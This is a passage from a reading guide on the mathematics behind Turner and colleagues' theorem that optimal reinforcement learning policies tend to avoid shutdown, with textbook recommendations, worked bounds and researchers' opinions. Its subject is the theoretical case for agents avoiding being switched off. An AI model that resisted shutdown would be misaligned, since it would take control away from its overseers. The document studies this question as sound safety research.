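Neither book covers PPO, deep neural networks or RLHF. Puterman wrote long before PPO and RLHF existed, and Lattimore and Szepesvári treat generalisation mainly through linear models.

Neither covers the exchange of rewards in steps 4 and 5 either, but those steps need very little mathematics. Any introduction to group theory explains orbits in a few pages. It would also clear up a confusing remark in the paper's lemma for these steps, where Turner and colleagues write that the exchange never sends two members of an orbit to the same place because it is not in the "stabilizer", the set of permutations that change nothing. That condition is unnecessary, because every permutation has an inverse and so cannot send two members to the same place.

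For networks, the textbook by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun is the natural next step. It moves from exact planning to policy gradients and function approximation, and discusses the methods from which PPO descends. The tutorial by Chi and colleagues is shorter and more current, though mostly tabular. Many of the tutorial's results give directly usable numbers. For example, the policy that is optimal under an entropy bonus of strength $\tau$ loses at most $\tau\ln A/(1-\gamma)$ in value, where $A$ is the number of actions. With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.05$, this is 0.35, just under the 0.36 that an agent loses by always going to off. This policy therefore can't always choose shutdown, though the bound still allows it to do so most of the time.

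The tutorial's section on RLHF also connects back to bandits. It describes a method that adds a term to the reward model's training. When engineers can collect new comparisons, the term favours rewards under which the best policy would score highly, which encourages exploration. When they have only a fixed dataset, they reverse its sign to encourage caution. The guarantees assume linear function approximation.

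Chi and colleagues close their tutorial by noting that practitioners have adopted DQN and PPO, which lack optimal theoretical support, and that with neural networks and enough engineering these often outperform the algorithms that have it. The tutorial is therefore more useful to an engineer for learning what can go wrong and why than for finding a replacement for PPO.

Szepesvári's summer school slides, *Large scale learning and planning in reinforcement learning* (2021), give the quickest overview. He proves the theorem on optimal policies in a few lines. No policy is worth more than the optimal value $v^*$, so choosing the best action for one step and collecting $v^*$ afterwards is worth at least $v^*$. The policy that is greedy with respect to $v^*$ always chooses that action. By repetition, following it for any number of steps and then collecting $v^*$ is worth at least $v^*$, and so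 is following it forever. Since it can't be worth more than $v^*$, it is optimal. His lecture notes for a course at the University of Alberta fill in the details.

The slides also show that a network able to represent the optimum won't necessarily find it. Even if the optimal action values are an exact linear function of $d$ known features, a planner with many actions may need a number of simulator calls that grows exponentially with the smaller of $d$ and the horizon $H$. If the optimal state values are linear and there are only a few actions, a manageable number of calls is enough, but that number grows roughly as $(dH/\delta)^A$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ the permitted error. With $dH/\delta=1{,}000$, that is about a million calls for two actions and $10^{30}$ for ten.

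Sutton and Barto's introductory textbook is the usual starting point, and Turner and colleagues credit it with the state-visit distribution. Its second edition introduces average reward but assumes that the long-run average doesn't depend on the starting state, which rules out the five-state example. Readers who find Puterman too terse can turn to Puterman and Chan's *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (2022), a gentler book in draft. It classifies policies by whether they use the history and whether they randomise, notes that lookup tables are impractical with many states, and has planned chapters on partial observation and policy-based reinforcement learning.

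### From proof step to chapter

The chapters and appendices in the table are Puterman's unless another text appears. The exercises all use the five-state example.

| Proof step | Concept | Chapter | Exercise and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | An optimal policy needs no memory, and visits determine value | 5 and 6 | Find the visits from start for "right, then B" at γ = 0.5. Start 1, hub 0.5, B 0.5. |
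| 1 | Long-run time shares | Appendix A, then 8 | Let the agent shuttle between A and B. It spends half its time in each. |
| 2 and 3 | Best average from each state | 9 | Check the first multichain equation in start. The larger of 0.6 and 0.7 is 0.7. |
| 3 | Outcomes that are never uniquely best | 6 and Appendix D | Show that shuttling never beats both A and B. A mean can't exceed the larger number. |
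| 4 and 5 | Permutations and orbits | Any introduction to group theory | Count the orbit of the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 by average reward. Right wins 5, off wins 2, and 3 are ties. |
| From average reward to γ near 1 | Bias and Blackwell optimality | 10 | Exercise 1 |
| Whether the agent ever learns the best ending | Regret and lower bounds | Lattimore and Szepesvári, stochastic bandits, lower bounds and the MDP chapter | Exercise 2 |

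Someone who already knows PPO can skip the introductory texts and read in this order:

1. Szepesvári's slides up to the theorem on optimal policies, to see the optimal value function treated as something other than a network's estimate.
2. Puterman's chapter 6, for policy evaluation, the optimality equation and linear programming. Most of the material on speeding up algorithms can wait.
3. Appendix A, the opening sections of chapter 8, and the optimality equations in chapter 9.
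4. The existence proof for Blackwell-optimal policies in chapter 10.
5. The main text of the 2021 paper, then its lemmas on permutations.
6. The stochastic part of *Bandit Algorithms* and its final chapter, before any attempt to apply the theorem to an agent that is still learning.
7. Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun on policy gradients, which leads back to PPO.

For step 5, it helps to ask about each theorem the questions Szepesvári recommends for any theoretical paper: what problem does it consider, what does it assume, what does it conclude, and could the result hold more generally? He remarks that some reinforcement learning theory papers never state the problem.

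### How researchers judge these texts

Vanessa Kosoy, who helped find the error in Turner's early claim, published a self-study list for people interested in her research programme, which applies learning theory to alignment. She called the list flawed and said she hadn't read every entry cover to cover. She still uses it with the trainees she supervises and keeps it more or less up to date.

From *Bandit Algorithms* she picks the parts on stochastic, adversarial and contextual bandits, and the final part, which includes the chapter on MDPs. She also lists the book by Agarwal and his co-authors and the paper on regret by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer. For the classical theory she picks the first three chapters of a handbook edited by Feinberg and Shwartz instead of Puterman's book, though Puterman co-wrote the handbook's chapter on bias. She doesn't list Sutton and Barto. The list suits her programme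 on agents that have to learn, and it is probably a better guide to the problem of unknown dynamics than to the shutdown proof.

Turner found Puterman's book thorough and theoretical, but also very old and very boring. Sutton and Barto was the best reinforcement learning textbook he had read, which he said wasn't saying much, since it was superficial and spent many pages on methods he rarely encountered again. He was surprised that the most useful beginner's material outside a class was *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, which is only a few pages long. He often finds it fastest to derive the MDP theory he needs himself, and he thinks he learned most of what he knows from doing research and talking to other students.

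Deriving the results oneself works for someone who writes proofs for a living. An engineer who wants to check a proof has less practice at derivation and more use for a reference. Self-derivation is also risky because nobody checks the result, and even Turner once misread one of his own theorems.

### Does the study repay an engineer's time?

In the forum discussion of the bandit experiments, Shah argued that people who want to persuade a research community, learn from its papers or forecast its progress need the background knowledge that the community expects. He was addressing alignment researchers who hadn't learned deep RL, but the argument also applies to engineers who want to judge alignment theorems. Another participant asked whether everyone should stop work and spend five years on a PhD, and pressed him for specific recommendations. Shah declined to give any because he worried that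 someone would study a book for two months on his recommendation and still not understand a deep RL paper.

Szepesvári gives three reasons to care about tabular results: they keep researchers from building on unclear definitions, a good abstraction may turn a large problem into a finite one, and they reveal limits that no algorithm can escape. The third matters most to an engineer, because if no learner can reliably solve a small problem, no network can reliably solve a class of larger problems that contains it. His example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem with $A$ untried actions, only one of which leads to reward. Every learner, including PPO, has an expected regret of at least $T(1-1/A)$ in some environment of this kind, which is 90% of the available reward if there are ten actions.

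The shutdown theorem, by contrast, describes what optimal policies do, and nothing guarantees that a property of optimal policies in small problems will carry over to neural networks in large ones. So the best reason for studying tabular theory doesn't justify relying on this theorem. Ngo goes further and thinks that theorising about optimal policies misleads people about real agents. If he is right, an engineer could spend several months studying Puterman and end up more confident but less accurate about how real agents behave.

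The first of Szepesvári's reasons does apply, and it probably requires only a few chapters. An engineer who has worked through chapter 9 can see that a regret bound for communicating MDPs doesn't cover an agent that can be switched off for good, and one who has read chapter 10 will ask which $\gamma$ a claim about "optimal" agents refers to. PPO's vocabulary makes it easy to miss both points. Whether avoiding such mistakes is worth several weeks of study depends on how often an engineer has to act on these theorems. For someone who only wants to understand this one, the hand proof in the five-state example is enough.
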